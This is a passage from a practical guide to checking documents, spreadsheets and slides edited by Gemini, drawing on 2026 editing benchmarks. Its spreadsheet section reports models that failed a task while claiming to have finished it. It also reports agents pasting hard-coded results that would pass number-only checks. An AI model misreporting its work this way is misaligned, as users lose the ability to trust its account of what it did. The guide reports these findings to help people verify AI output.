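The researchers used OpenAI's models to test what makes the damage worse. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 with a document of 1,000 tokens (about a page and a half at Google's rate) and 59.9 with one of 10,000 tokens (about 15 pages). After two interactions, the scores were much closer, at 97.3 and 90.1. A brief trial on a long report could therefore give a user too much confidence.

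Irrelevant files also did some harm. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8, though the difference after two interactions was only 0.4 points. Attaching only the files Gemini needs for the edit is sensible and also saves some of the usage allowance.

Scores fell by an average of 6 points when Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT 5.4, the best of the four, fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The researchers had expected that tools might help, because a model that can run code can change one line of a file and leave the rest alone, while a model without tools has to write out the whole file again. But the models often wrote out whole files anyway, and using the tools gave them more text to process. The researchers describe their setup as basic, so this result doesn't show that a well-designed editor would have the same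 trouble.

The losses also continued beyond 20 interactions. GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7 after 100, although the decline had slowed by then.

Pictures fared much worse than text. A small test covered nine image models, including three from Google, in six image-editing environments. The best model kept only about 30% of the original after 20 interactions. Anyone who asks Gemini to change a picture in a PDF should keep the original image file, since Gemini may not be able to restore it.

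### How well the results apply to Gemini's editor

Microsoft responded to discussion of the paper with a follow-up note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The note describes the benchmark as a stress test for work that an AI system does with little human checking between steps, and says it doesn't measure whether the AI completes its tasks or satisfies its users. According to the note, commercial products can reduce the errors with automatic checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft gives no scores for such a product, so we can't tell how much these measures help.

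DELEGATE-52 is also harder than most of what people do in the Gemini app. Splitting and merging a ledger affects every line, and the researchers found that such restructuring causes more errors than local changes. Someone who asks Gemini for 20 small corrections to a letter shouldn't expect to lose 19% of it.

The benchmark also uses plain text files, not Word documents or PDFs. All the models tested are older than Gemini 4, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones. Newer models may well do better, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 in the study. Nobody has run the benchmark on Gemini's in-chat editor, where the user can look at the file after every change and correct it.

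The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how well the editor performs. The pattern of errors is probably more useful, because any model that rewrites text could make a rare, large mistake that stays in the file.

### Studies of smaller edits

Several other studies from 2026 are closer to ordinary office work. Most test AI agents, which are models with tools for opening and changing files.

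An AI agent asked to edit one part of a document can also change other parts. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having six agents fix the formatting of one item, such as a heading or a table, in real Word documents, then checking the other items. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, leaving everything else unchanged in 90.6% of tasks, compared with 55.7% for GPT-5.4. The unwanted changes included altered text and formatting that spread to unrelated items. The test included no Gemini models, but since even the best agent may have changed something else in almost one task in ten, it is worth checking more than the paragraph the user selected.

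Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a fairly recent Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *WordEval*. They gave eight agents 546 single edits to make in Word, such as bolding a word, and 96 requests that combined several edits.

| | Single edits completed correctly | Combined requests completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.9% | 49.0% |
| People (average of three) | 85.2% | 69.4% |

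Gemini did poorly, but most of its failures were the 41.7% of cases in which it returned no document at all. Users would notice a missing file, so the score reflects how well Gemini worked with that particular set of tools more than how often it damages a document without the user noticing.

The main reason to make one request at a time is that the result is easier to check. The table gives only weak evidence that it also makes the agent more accurate. A combined request contained more than three edits on average, and the agent had to get all of them right. Claude Opus 5 completed 84.4% of the combined requests, but would have completed only about 64% if it had failed each part independently and as often as it failed a single edit. The combined requests may have used easier edits, but combining them doesn't seem to have made Claude much less accurate.

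Longer jobs seem to be harder. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and checked directly whether each finished file met the request. GPT-5.5 completed 72.5% of single edits but only 23.7% of tasks that drew on several documents. Both averages include results with a very restrictive set of tools, so they understate what the model can do. With its best tools, it completed 67.1% of all tasks. In one failed PDF task, an agent edited individual pages but left old or misplaced pages in the finished file. After any change to a PDF's pages, users should check that every page is there and in the right order.

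A correct edit can also make another part of the document wrong. If Gemini changes a chart's caption, a paragraph six pages later may still refer to the old one. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with six models and 1,900 test cases. When the models saw the whole document but changed only one section, they averaged 56% for consistency, which included whether cross-references still pointed to the right place. The researchers then built a system that records which parts of a document depend on each other and shows the model only the relevant ones, which raised the average to 76%. Even with this system, the score was only 54% for moving or renumbering sections, so cross-references need particular attention after those changes.

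### When better wording changes the meaning

Formatting checks can't show whether a rewritten sentence still means the same thing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared revisions by three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, with students' own revisions of 86 essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits or only for grammar corrections.

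One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, which was supposed to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's argument but leaves in the conclusion that America isn't ready. Someone skimming for spelling and style could easily miss the contradiction.

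This study probably overstates the risk for a simple grammar check today. The models are old, and they received an expert's comments on each essay. Those comments included suggestions about content, so some of the changes may have been attempts to follow them. But the example shows that telling a model to correct only the grammar doesn't guarantee that it will preserve the argument.

Models can also follow only part of an instruction. In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors who used AI to answer patients' questions, one doctor asked the AI to delete the second and fourth sentences, but it deleted only the second. The doctor had to ask again to delete the other, which had become the third sentence. The study found five cases of the AI not following an editing instruction exactly. Highlighted changes helped the doctors catch such mistakes quickly.

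### A procedure for checking

The following steps suit important documents, such as a report for a client or a letter to many people. For an informal note, reading the changed paragraph is probably enough.

1. Download the file before asking for any changes, and keep that copy untouched. Save another copy whenever you have checked an edit and are happy with it. Version history can do part of this job once the file is in Google Docs, but you shouldn't count on it for a file that exists only in the chat.

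2. Type small corrections yourself when you already know the right words.

3. For everything else, ask for one change at a time and say where it ends. "Shorten the second paragraph under Costs and leave the rest of the document alone" is easier to check than "tidy up the report". If something goes wrong, you also know which request caused it.

4. Compare the new version with the last copy you checked. Word has a Compare command on its Review tab, and Google Docs has one in its Tools menu. For a PDF, you can copy the text of each version into its own document and compare those, then look through the pages for problems with the layout.

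5. Check names and figures first, including dates, amounts and units. Then look for anything missing, such as a condition, a footnote or an item in a list. After that, read the changed sentences for their meaning and follow any cross-references to the part that changed.

6. Before sending the document, compare it with the untouched copy from the first step. This gives you a second chance to find a mistake that you accepted earlier.

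Using a comparison command is better than asking Gemini what it changed. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge how closely a damaged document matched the original. When the two were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the benchmark's own scores. AI judges also tended to overrate documents that looked similar to the original but contained important errors. A comparison command will mark a changed digit, although it doesn't interpret the text.

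Looking at the two versions side by side is also less reliable, at least for formatting. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 pictures of pages before and after an edit, along with a list of possible changes, and it found only about a third of the changes that had actually been made. It often missed differences in fonts and line spacing. People may do better, but most readers would overlook changes like these.

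Comparing versions can't reveal a mistake that was already in Gemini's first draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of people revising AI-written text in their own style, participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. The first draft therefore needs checking against its sources before later versions are compared with it.

### A friendlier letter with the wrong price

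Suppose a teacher has used Gemini to write a letter to parents about a school trip to the coast. The teacher has checked the letter and saved a copy. One paragraph says:

> The trip costs £48 per pupil. Please pay by Friday 14 May. Pupils who have not paid by then will lose their place, unless they have applied for a grant.

This sounds rather stern, so the teacher highlights the paragraph and asks Gemini to make it friendlier. The new version says:

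> We can't wait to take everyone to the coast! The trip is just £45 per pupil. Please pay by Friday 14 May so that we can keep your child's place.

The tone is better, and nothing in the paragraph looks wrong. The comparison command is less helpful than usual because Gemini has reworded almost everything, so most of the paragraph is marked as changed. Gemini has also changed a price, which is easy to miss among the harmless edits.

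The teacher therefore lists the facts in the old paragraph and looks for each one in the new paragraph. The deadline is the same, but the price is £3 lower. The exception for families who have applied for a grant is missing, so some parents might think they have to pay by 14 May to keep their child's place.

Asking Gemini to fix these problems could introduce new ones, so the teacher types "£48" and adds a sentence by hand: "If you have applied for a grant, we will keep your child's place even if you haven't paid yet." The paragraph stays friendly, and the teacher saves it as the new checked copy.

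If the teacher had missed the wrong price, the next edit could have used it to calculate another. A request to add the cost for two children would probably have produced £90 instead of £96. Comparing that version with the previous one would have marked the £90 as new, but not the £45, which was in both. The £90 would also have looked right, because it is twice £45. The teacher would have had to check the untouched copy to find that both prices were wrong.

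## Creating and editing a spreadsheet

If Gemini enters a correct total as a number instead of a formula, the total won't update when someone changes the figures it was calculated from. Reading the displayed numbers won't reveal this problem, so a spreadsheet needs different checks from a letter or a report.

Google's help page has a sample prompt that asks for a pie chart of monthly expenses: rent 1,200, groceries 300, gas 60, electricity 80 and internet 50, a total of 1,690. This section uses the same budget but changes "gas" to "petrol", because a British reader who saw gas listed next to electricity would probably think of heating. Gemini could make the same mistake and count the fuel as a household bill when the user wanted separate totals for transport and household bills.

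### Describing the spreadsheet

Because the phone app can't edit spreadsheets, the user opens the Gemini app in a web browser and describes the file. One of Google's sample prompts is "Create a spreadsheet for my students' math progress with weekly scores." Gemini can create a spreadsheet from that prompt, but it has to choose the number of students and weeks, the maximum score, and whether to include averages.

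A better request says what goes in the rows and columns, which units to use and what to calculate. It also asks for formulas:

> Make a Google Sheet for a monthly household budget in pounds. Put each item in its own row: rent 1,200, groceries 300, petrol 60, electricity 80, internet 50. Column A is the item, column B is the monthly cost and column C is its share of the total. Below the costs, add a monthly total and then a yearly total. Use a formula for every calculated cell so the results update when I change a cost.

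The result should look something like this:

| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Item | Monthly cost (£) | Share of total |
| 2 | Rent | 1,200 | 71.0% |
| 3 | Groceries | 300 | 17.8% |
| 4 | Petrol | 60 | 3.6% |
| 5 | Electricity | 80 | 4.7% |
| 6 | Internet | 50 | 3.0% |
| 7 | Monthly total | 1,690 | |
| 8 | Yearly total | 20,280 | |

Each cell's name combines its column letter and row number, so the rent is in B2. A formula starts with an equals sign. B7 should contain `=SUM(B2:B6)`, which adds everything from B2 to B6, and B8 should contain `=B7*12`.

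The formula for rent's share, in C2, should be `=B2/$B$7`. Copying a formula down a column normally shifts its cell references down too, but the dollar signs keep the reference to the total fixed. Without them, the formula in the groceries row would become `=B3/B8`, which divides groceries by the yearly total and gives a share of 1.5% instead of 17.8%.

There is some evidence that detailed requests work better. In *Back to the Future* (2026), Uniyal, Singh and colleagues at Microsoft removed some of the formulas, charts and other features from finished workbooks that people had made. They then asked AI models to put these features back and checked the results against the original workbooks. They call this method a "workbook time machine" because it returns a file to an earlier state.

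They wrote three versions of each request, from detailed to brief. In one example, the longest version includes the formula for body mass index (BMI), the cells for the results, and the data and labels for a chart. The shortest is only a request for a scatter chart of age and BMI, so the model must calculate BMI first without being told to.

Claude Opus 4.6 got 27% of the tasks completely right when given the longest requests and 18% when given the shortest. GPT-5.4's score fell from 21% to 13%. Scores that gave credit for partly correct work fell much less.

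The marking probably exaggerates the difference. A short request may not say where the answer should go, so a model could put a correct total in a sensible place and still lose marks because the original author had put it elsewhere. About 26% of the failures on the shortest requests had the result in the wrong place, but in 62% the result was missing or the wrong shape, which most users would mind. Only 12% had the right shape and place but wrong values.

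The study didn't test Gemini, and it looked at adding to existing workbooks. Still, it makes sense to spell out anything that would be annoying to get wrong, such as whether to include a yearly total, and let Gemini choose the rest.

### Revising it and opening it in Google Sheets

When the preview appears, the user should first check that it contains all five costs and both totals. Gemini's message about the file is less reliable than the file itself. In the workbook study, Claude models that failed almost completely still claimed to have finished the job 81% of the time, and OpenAI's models did so 43% of the time.

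It is easiest to change the rent or correct a misspelled label by hand. A selection request suits a change to one part, such as showing the shares in column C without decimals. The user needs a whole-file request to turn the budget into a twelve-month plan with a column for each month. Gemini may then rewrite formulas that the user has already checked, and errors can build up over several such requests, as they do in text.

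The user can also ask for a chart. The still image in GadgetBond doesn't show whether the chart updates when someone edits the numbers, so that is worth testing.

It is a good idea to export an important spreadsheet to Drive and open it in Google Sheets to check its formulas before relying on it. Clicking a cell in Sheets shows its formula above the grid, but it is unclear whether the in-chat preview does the same.

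An Excel file can keep its formulas too. CSV and PDF are poor choices for a budget that will change, because saving a spreadsheet in either format normally keeps only the results. Someone who opened a CSV copy of the budget would see 1,690 but not the formula used to calculate it.

### Hard-coded values

If the rent goes up to 1,300 and the user types the new figure into B2, a formula in B7 will update the monthly total to 1,790. If Gemini typed the number 1,690 into B7 instead of a formula, the total won't change, and the household will budget £100 a month too little.

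A number typed into a cell where a formula should calculate it is called a hard-coded value. This table shows what one of them does to the rest of the budget, assuming that all the other formulas are correct:

| | Before the rent rise | After, with a formula in B7 | After, with 1,690 typed into B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Monthly total | 1,690 | 1,790 | 1,690 |
| Yearly total | 20,280 | 21,480 | 20,280 |
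| Rent's share | 71.0% | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| All shares added together | 100% | 100% | 105.9% |

In the last column, the yearly total and the shares are wrong because their formulas use the monthly total. The shares add up to 106%, which is a clue to the error, but a budget without shares would not have that clue. Before the rent rise, the good and bad versions look identical.

Strong AI systems also make the mistake of hard-coding values. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 18 AI agents on building financial workbooks from scratch, using tasks from modelling competitions and a training course. It graded the formulas and formatting as well as the answers. Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel and ChatGPT Pro tended to type in values instead of formulas, although the values were usually correct.

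The researchers suggest that these agents can do the calculations outside the spreadsheet but fail to turn them into formulas. In one task, a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude pasted in correct results without the formulas behind them. It would have scored full marks on a test that only compared numbers, but nobody could have traced a result back to its inputs or tried a different assumption.

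These examples come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, so they don't show how often Gemini hard-codes values, but they are a good reason to ask for formulas and check that Gemini used them.

A total can start with an equals sign and still not update when the costs change. `=1200+300+60+80+50` is a formula, but it doesn't refer to the cells that contain the costs, so its result would still be 1,690 after the rent rise. Many numbers do need to be typed in, though, such as the rent, which should be in one labelled cell where the user can find it.

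The user should type the new rent rather than ask Gemini to change it, because Gemini might also replace the total of 1,690 with 1,790. The budget would then look right, but the total would still be hard-coded. If the total doesn't change in the preview, the user should repeat the test in Google Sheets, in case the preview doesn't recalculate straight away. To fix a hard-coded total, the user can type the formula or ask Gemini to "replace the number in B7 with a formula that adds B2 to B6".

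### Why two tests gave such different scores

In March, Google vice president Kim (2026) reported in *Reimagining content creation with Gemini in Google Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive* that Gemini in Google Sheets had completed 70.48% of the tasks in a benchmark called SpreadsheetBench, which Kim wrote "nears human expert ability". Thurrott's *Google Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive Get Major Gemini Updates* gives the human score as 71.33% and the runner-up, an agent from Kingsoft Office, as 69.96%. Gemini led the runner-up by only about five of the benchmark's 912 tasks.

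Scores on this test had risen quickly. *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie et al., 2026) cites earlier results of 45.5% for ChatGPT Agent and 20.0% for Copilot, both with access to Excel.

A harder test, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), came out in June. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 34.89% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 23.68%. Gemini's score was lower than in March because the two tests used different tasks and scoring methods, not because it had become worse at spreadsheets.

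| | SpreadsheetBench | *SpreadsheetBench 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 912 | 321 |
| Source of the tasks | Online forums | Financial reports and company filings |
| Average worksheets per file | About 1.4 | 11.8 |
| Average length of the instructions | 86 words | 429 words |
| What was tested | Gemini in Google Sheets | Gemini 3.1 Pro with the researchers' tools |
| Gemini's score | 70.48% | 23.68% |

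Questions on spreadsheet forums are usually about one problem, such as a formula that won't work. The tasks in the newer test are more like an analyst's work. Finance experts built complete workbooks, then removed parts or added errors for the AI to fix. An average task requires changes to 594 cells, often on worksheets that depend on each other.

The marking is also stricter. Chi and colleagues explain that each task in the older test specifies which part of the spreadsheet to compare with the answer. In the newer test, every cell in the workbook has to match, except in the chart tasks, so an agent fails if it writes the right formula but accidentally changes another worksheet.

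Google also tested a finished product, while the later researchers gave each model the same three basic tools for running commands, viewing the workbook and submitting the answer. The scores can't show how much of the gap comes from this difference and how much from harder tasks.

A household budget is more like a forum question than a corporate model with 15 worksheets, so 24% is probably much too pessimistic an estimate for it.

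### Right cells and right workbooks

The breakdown of Gemini 3.1 Pro's results shows how an AI can get most of a spreadsheet right and still fail most tasks.

| Type of task | Average worksheets | Required cells right | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 1.2 | 86.1% | 28.9% |
| Building or completing a financial model | 15.3 | 85.3% | 31.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 21.1 | 41.9% | 7.0% |
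| Making charts | 1.7 | Not measured | 41.7% |
| All tasks | 11.8 | 70.9% | 23.7% |

Cell-level accuracy is the share of cells needing changes that end up with the right value. Task-level accuracy is the share of workbooks in which every cell is right. An AI judge instead marked the 24 chart tasks against a checklist. Gemini completed 66 of the other 297 tasks, or 22%.

Small error rates matter when a task has many cells. The template tasks required changing 66 cells on average. If each cell independently had a 99% chance of being right, all 66 would be right only about 51.5% of the time (0.99^66).

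Real mistakes aren't spread evenly across cells. If Gemini's 86% accuracy on templates applied to each cell independently, it would complete a 66-cell task only about once in 20,000 attempts. It actually completed 29% of the templates. This comparison is rough because the tasks vary in size, but that variation can't explain such a large gap. Gemini must have made many mistakes in some workbooks and none in others.

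This makes sense because cells depend on each other. A wrong monthly total in the household budget also makes the yearly total and all five shares wrong, so one mistake produces seven wrong cells. In one of the financial tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 used sensible textbook formulas that didn't match the workbook's layout, and only 4.1% of the required cells were right.

If Gemini copied one formula down a column, the cells will probably all be right or all be wrong, so checking many of them is less useful than it seems. It is better to check one cell for each different calculation, then look for any cell that breaks the pattern.

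The low scores for finding errors matter if you plan to ask Gemini to check its own work. The instructions for these tasks didn't say what was wrong or where, and Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected only 24% of the cells affected by "embedded hardcodes" and 21% of those affected by mismatched units. A one-page budget is much easier to check than 21 worksheets, but a specific question, such as "Does B7 include every cost in column B?", is still likely to work better than "Are there any mistakes?"

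### The same model in different products

The software around a model also matters because it determines which tools the model can use and how much of the workbook it sees. Yen and colleagues found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own products than in software the researchers had built. The researchers couldn't say exactly why, because they couldn't see how the companies' products worked.

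A product made for spreadsheets isn't always the better choice. Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel both produced lower-quality workbooks than the general web version of Claude. *SpreadsheetBench 2* also tested four spreadsheet products on 30 difficult tasks, and none beat the leading models using the paper's basic tools. Claude for Excel scored highest of the four, at 15.4%.

The way a model gives commands to the spreadsheet also affects its accuracy. In the study by Uniyal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 got 33.7% of tasks with the shortest requests completely right when it used Excel's built-in programming language, but only 18.7% when it edited the file with Python.

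The 70.48% score for Gemini in Google Sheets therefore doesn't apply to the in-chat editor, even if both use the same model. If the editor gets a formula wrong, opening the file in Sheets and asking Gemini there may give a better result.

The results for simpler work are encouraging. Yen and colleagues graded their tasks by difficulty. The best agent scored 92.4 out of 100 on tasks that people could generally do without much financial knowledge, and the best score on medium-hard tasks was 72.6. The scores measure overall quality, not the share of workbooks without errors. An AI judge gave the scores, and it agreed with human experts on 92% of the 408 decisions the researchers compared.

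Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is older than Gemini 4, came behind the leading Claude and OpenAI models in the researchers' own software.

### Checking a spreadsheet

These checks take a few minutes for a household budget. They work best in this order, on a copy of the file in Google Sheets or Excel.

1. **Inspect the formulas.** In Google Sheets, choose View, then Show, then Formulas to display them all at once. B7, B8 and the shares in column C should all contain formulas. Look for a plain number in any of those cells, for costs typed inside a formula, and for a formula that doesn't follow the same pattern as its neighbours.

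2. **Change one input.** Type 1,300 over the rent. The monthly total should rise to 1,790 and the yearly total to 21,480. This shows whether the results really depend on the rent, which can be hard to tell from a long formula. Change the rent back afterwards.

3. **Recompute one total by hand.** Add the five original costs on a calculator and compare the answer with B7. This catches mistakes that the previous check can miss. If the formula is `=SUM(B2:B5)`, for example, it leaves out the internet bill. The total would rise from 1,640 to 1,740 when the rent went up, so it would change by the right amount but be £50 too low both times.

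4. **Check the ranges and units.** Ranges often go wrong when someone adds a row. If the user adds a water bill of 40 below the internet bill, the total should be 1,730, but the formula may still stop at B6 and give 1,690. A range can also include too much. If Gemini adds a subtotal of 130 for electricity and internet, and then counts it along with the two bills, the total will be 1,820.

Comparing the costs with the original bills can catch errors in units. If electricity costs £240 every three months but someone enters 240 as the monthly cost, the total will be 1,850 instead of 1,690. Adding up the column again with a calculator won't catch this, because the result will still be 1,850.

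5. **Compare each chart with its data.** In a pie chart of the budget, rent should take up about 71% of the circle. If the chart includes the monthly total as if it were another expense, the total will fill half the circle and rent will shrink to about 36%. Check the labels as well, then change the rent again and see whether its slice grows. If it doesn't, the chart may be a picture or use a separate copy of the numbers, and the user will need to make a new one whenever the budget changes.

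## Creating and editing a presentation

The text of a presentation is worth settling before Gemini designs the slides. A slide has a fixed size, so a sentence added later may cover a picture or run off the bottom edge instead of pushing the following text down the page, as it would in a report.

The editor can create, edit and export a basic presentation. Brayall (2026), in *Build (and Edit!) Slideshows in Gemini*, tried it for a high school's digital learning blog, asking for a presentation on NASA's early space programmes with large type and little text on each slide. Brayall could click on any slide's text to change it, and could highlight "Ablative Heat Shield" and have Gemini add a definition for the students. The Export button offered Google Slides, PDF and PowerPoint. This was one person's trial of one presentation, so it's weak evidence of how reliably the editor works.

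### Settling the outline

The user should first decide on the presentation's audience, length and main claim. For example, a community library that wants its trustees to pay for Saturday opening could plan five slides for them, with the main claim that a year of Saturday opening is worth £18,000.

This request is too vague:

> Make a presentation about our library budget.

Gemini would have to guess whether the deck should report last year's spending or ask for money. It would also have no figures, so it might invent some. A better request supplies them and asks only for an outline:

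> Write an outline for a five-slide presentation asking our library's trustees to approve £18,000 for a year of Saturday opening. The costs are staff £12,000, heating and lighting £3,600, cleaning £1,400 and publicity £1,000. In a survey, 220 of 400 members said they would visit on Saturdays. Opening on Saturday mornings only would cost £10,000. We need a decision in March to open on 1 May. Give each slide a title that states its point. Use only these figures, and don't make the slides yet.

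The outline might look like this:

| Slide | Title | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | We need £18,000 to open on Saturdays | The request in one sentence |
| 2 | Over half of surveyed members would come | The survey result |
| 3 | Staff account for two-thirds of the cost | A chart of the four costs |
| 4 | Opening only in the morning would cost £10,000 | A comparison of the two options |
| 5 | Please approve the £18,000 in March | The decision and the opening date |

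The user can quickly test the argument by reading only the titles. A user who thinks the trustees will ask about money first can switch slides 2 and 3, which at this stage means swapping two lines.

The same change is harder to make in a finished deck. The cost slide might begin "To meet this demand", which makes no sense before the trustees have seen the survey. Merging two slides is harder still, because Gemini has to shorten the text and rearrange it, and it may alter something else in the process. In *PPTArena* (Ofengenden, Man and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for editing PowerPoint files, changes to a deck's structure affected 11.2 slides on average, compared with 6.8 for changes to its content.

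Once the outline is right, the user can ask for the slides:

> Make a Google Slides deck from this outline. Use a plain design with large text, no more than 30 words on a slide, and a bar chart on slide 3. Keep the titles exactly as written.

Brayall also suggests uploading an existing slideshow if the new one should match its style.

### Revising the deck

In the preview, the user should check the order of the slides, the amount of text on each one and whether the chart has all four costs. It's best to fix the layout before polishing the wording, since a new layout may need shorter sentences.

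The user can type small corrections and ask Gemini for larger ones, as in a document. If a change belongs on one slide, the request should name that slide and say what must stay the same:

> On slide 3, sort the bars from largest to smallest and put the amount above each one. Keep the title, colours and figures, and don't change any other slide.

Requests to change the tone need limits too. "Make this more professional" could affect the wording, pictures, colours and fonts of every slide. In TechRadar's *Gemini can redesign entire presentations with one prompt*, a parent tried Gemini's redesign feature on a child's fun art lesson and got what the headline calls a "corporate monstrosity". For the library, a safer prompt would be "Make the wording on slides 2 and 4 friendlier, but keep the titles, figures and design".

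Restricting a request to one slide can also be a mistake. If heating and lighting go up to £4,200, the total becomes £18,600. Correcting only the chart would leave slides 1 and 5 asking for £18,000. Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, call this under-editing, and call unrequested changes over-editing. A request that avoids both would be:

> Heating and lighting will now cost £4,200, so the total is £18,600. Update the chart on slide 3 and the total on slides 1 and 5. Don't change anything else.

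The £10,000 on slide 4 may be out of date as well, because opening in the morning also uses heating. Gemini can't work out the new figure from the deck, so the user has to supply it.

### How well AI edits existing slides

In *EditPPT*, Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) measured both under-editing and over-editing. They wrote 183 requests for 28 decks that people had made. On each slide that needed editing, they labelled whether each object had to change, could change or had to stay the same. A request to change the font of all body text, for example, might allow a new font in the footnotes but not in the titles. A program compared the files before and after each edit, and an AI judge helped assess 26 tasks that had no single right answer, such as translations.

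A task counted as complete only if the system made every requested change and no unauthorised ones. The table shows four of the software and model combinations the researchers tested. EditPPT is their own system. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding tool, and they used it with an add-on for PowerPoint files.

| System and model | Tasks completed | Slides where it made at least part of the requested change | Edited slides with no damage to other objects |
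|---|---|---|---|
| EditPPT with Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.8% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| PPTPilot with GPT-6 Sol | 51.4% | 83.3% | 98.3% |
| Talk to Your Slides with GPT-6 Sol | 35.5% | 76.6% | 93.6% |

Claude Code got something right on almost every slide but still failed about a quarter of the tasks. The average task covered 9.4 slides, and missing or damaging one slide was enough to fail the task. Claude Code completed 74% of tasks on decks of up to ten slides and 84% on decks of 11 to 30, but only 56% on longer decks.

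Missed slides are easy to overlook. In one task, EditPPT with GPT-6 Sol was asked to turn the small section-number badge gold on all 18 slides that had one, but it changed only 14. The software treats an unedited slide as already correct, so it skipped its usual check on the other four.

The opposite error was common when a single agent replaced EditPPT's team of specialised agents. The single agent changed 98 slides it should have left alone, compared with nine for the full system. Most of these errors came from requests to change every slide that met some condition. Giving Gemini slide numbers is therefore safer than asking it to decide which slides qualify, at least in a deck short enough to look through.

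The comparison program couldn't check how the slides looked, so the researchers examined 3,149 changed slides from two runs of EditPPT. They found a new, serious visual defect on 116 of them, or 3.7%. On one slide with white text in a dark box, changing the font also turned the text black. If Gemini caused defects at the same rate and they were independent, a request that changed all five library slides would leave at least one defect about 17% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the study tested no Google models.

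In PPTArena, Ofengenden and colleagues tested Gemini CLI, a command-line tool running Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 100 decks with about 1,340 edits. One AI judge scored how well each system followed the instructions, and another scored how the slides looked and took off marks for unrequested changes. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Gemini CLI scored 1.92 out of 5 for instructions and 2.15 for appearance. The researchers' own system, PPTPilot, did best, with 2.45 and 2.74.

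These scores are probably too low for a simple deck. The average task needed 13.4 separate operations across 8.3 slides, and the appearance judge was told to choose the lower score when in doubt. Human experts gave PPTPilot higher scores on a sample of the tasks, 3.86 for instructions and 3.81 for appearance.

The systems did worst on tasks that combined text, pictures and layout. Several resized pictures and then matched them with the wrong captions. When asked to shorten "Second Quarter" to "Q2", ChatGPT Agent made the label overlap other objects. In another deck, it was supposed to translate the Kazakh and keep the French, but it did the reverse.

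Linked files are harder still to edit. Wu and Wu gave three AI products, including OpenAI's Codex, 50 tasks that each involved a spreadsheet, a document and a deck of more than 100 slides. The products returned usable files for 92% to 100% of the tasks but never met every requirement of a task. The marking was so strict that acceptable wording sometimes failed, so a file that fell short may still have been useful. But getting a file back is little evidence that the edit is complete.

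### What stays editable after export

Text should stay editable in Google Slides. Brayall, who used to avoid AI slideshows because they were often flat images, reports that users can keep editing the deck there. Brayall doesn't say whether charts and diagrams are also editable, or how the PowerPoint version behaves.

Google's *New ways to create faster with Gemini in Docs, Sheets, Slides* promises "fully editable diagrams" from the Gemini assistant inside Slides, but the in-chat editor may produce diagrams differently. Charts are a particular worry in Google Slides because Kim and colleagues found that the Slides version of their system couldn't edit them.

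One slide is enough to find out:

> Make a one-slide Google Slides deck with a title, a bar chart of staff £12,000, heating £3,600 and cleaning £1,400, and a diagram of three boxes joined by arrows.

The user should export this presentation to Slides and also download it as a PowerPoint file, because a chart may stay editable in one format and become a picture in the other. To check, the user changes a word in the title in each program and then tries to change the heating cost to £6,000. PowerPoint normally keeps a chart's figures in a small workbook inside the file, which the user can open by right-clicking the chart and choosing Edit Data. In Google Slides, the figures are usually in a linked Google Sheet.

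| What the user finds | What Gemini made | How to correct a figure |
|---|---|---|
| The figures open, and changing one changes its bar | A real chart | Edit the figure |
| Each bar is a separate rectangle with no figures behind it | A drawing of a chart | Resize the bar and retype its label |
| The bars can't be selected separately, and there are no figures | A picture | Replace it with a new chart |

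The user can check the diagram by typing in one of its boxes and then moving the box. If the arrow doesn't move with it, the diagram is still editable but will take longer to rearrange.

If the chart turns out to be a picture or a drawing, it's better to rebuild it in Google Sheets or PowerPoint and insert that version into the deck. A drawing is riskier than a picture because someone can retype a label without noticing that the bar's height no longer matches it.

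Gemini can still help with a presentation after it is exported to Slides. Google announced on 30 October that Gemini in Slides can edit several slides or a whole presentation from one prompt, according to HelenTech's *Google スライドの Gemini、複数スライドやプレゼンテーション全体を 1 つのプロンプトでまとめて編集可能に* (2026). A PDF is best once nobody needs to change the slides.

### Checking the slides

The user should check the deck in the program that will display it. If that program lacks one of the deck's fonts, it will substitute another, which can make a title wrap onto a second line and cover the text below.

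1. **Look at every slide at full size.** Look for text that overflows its box, objects that overlap, and text too close in colour to its background. Page numbers, footers and web addresses deserve a separate look, because the people who reviewed defects for Kim and colleagues often disagreed about or missed the ones in these small elements.

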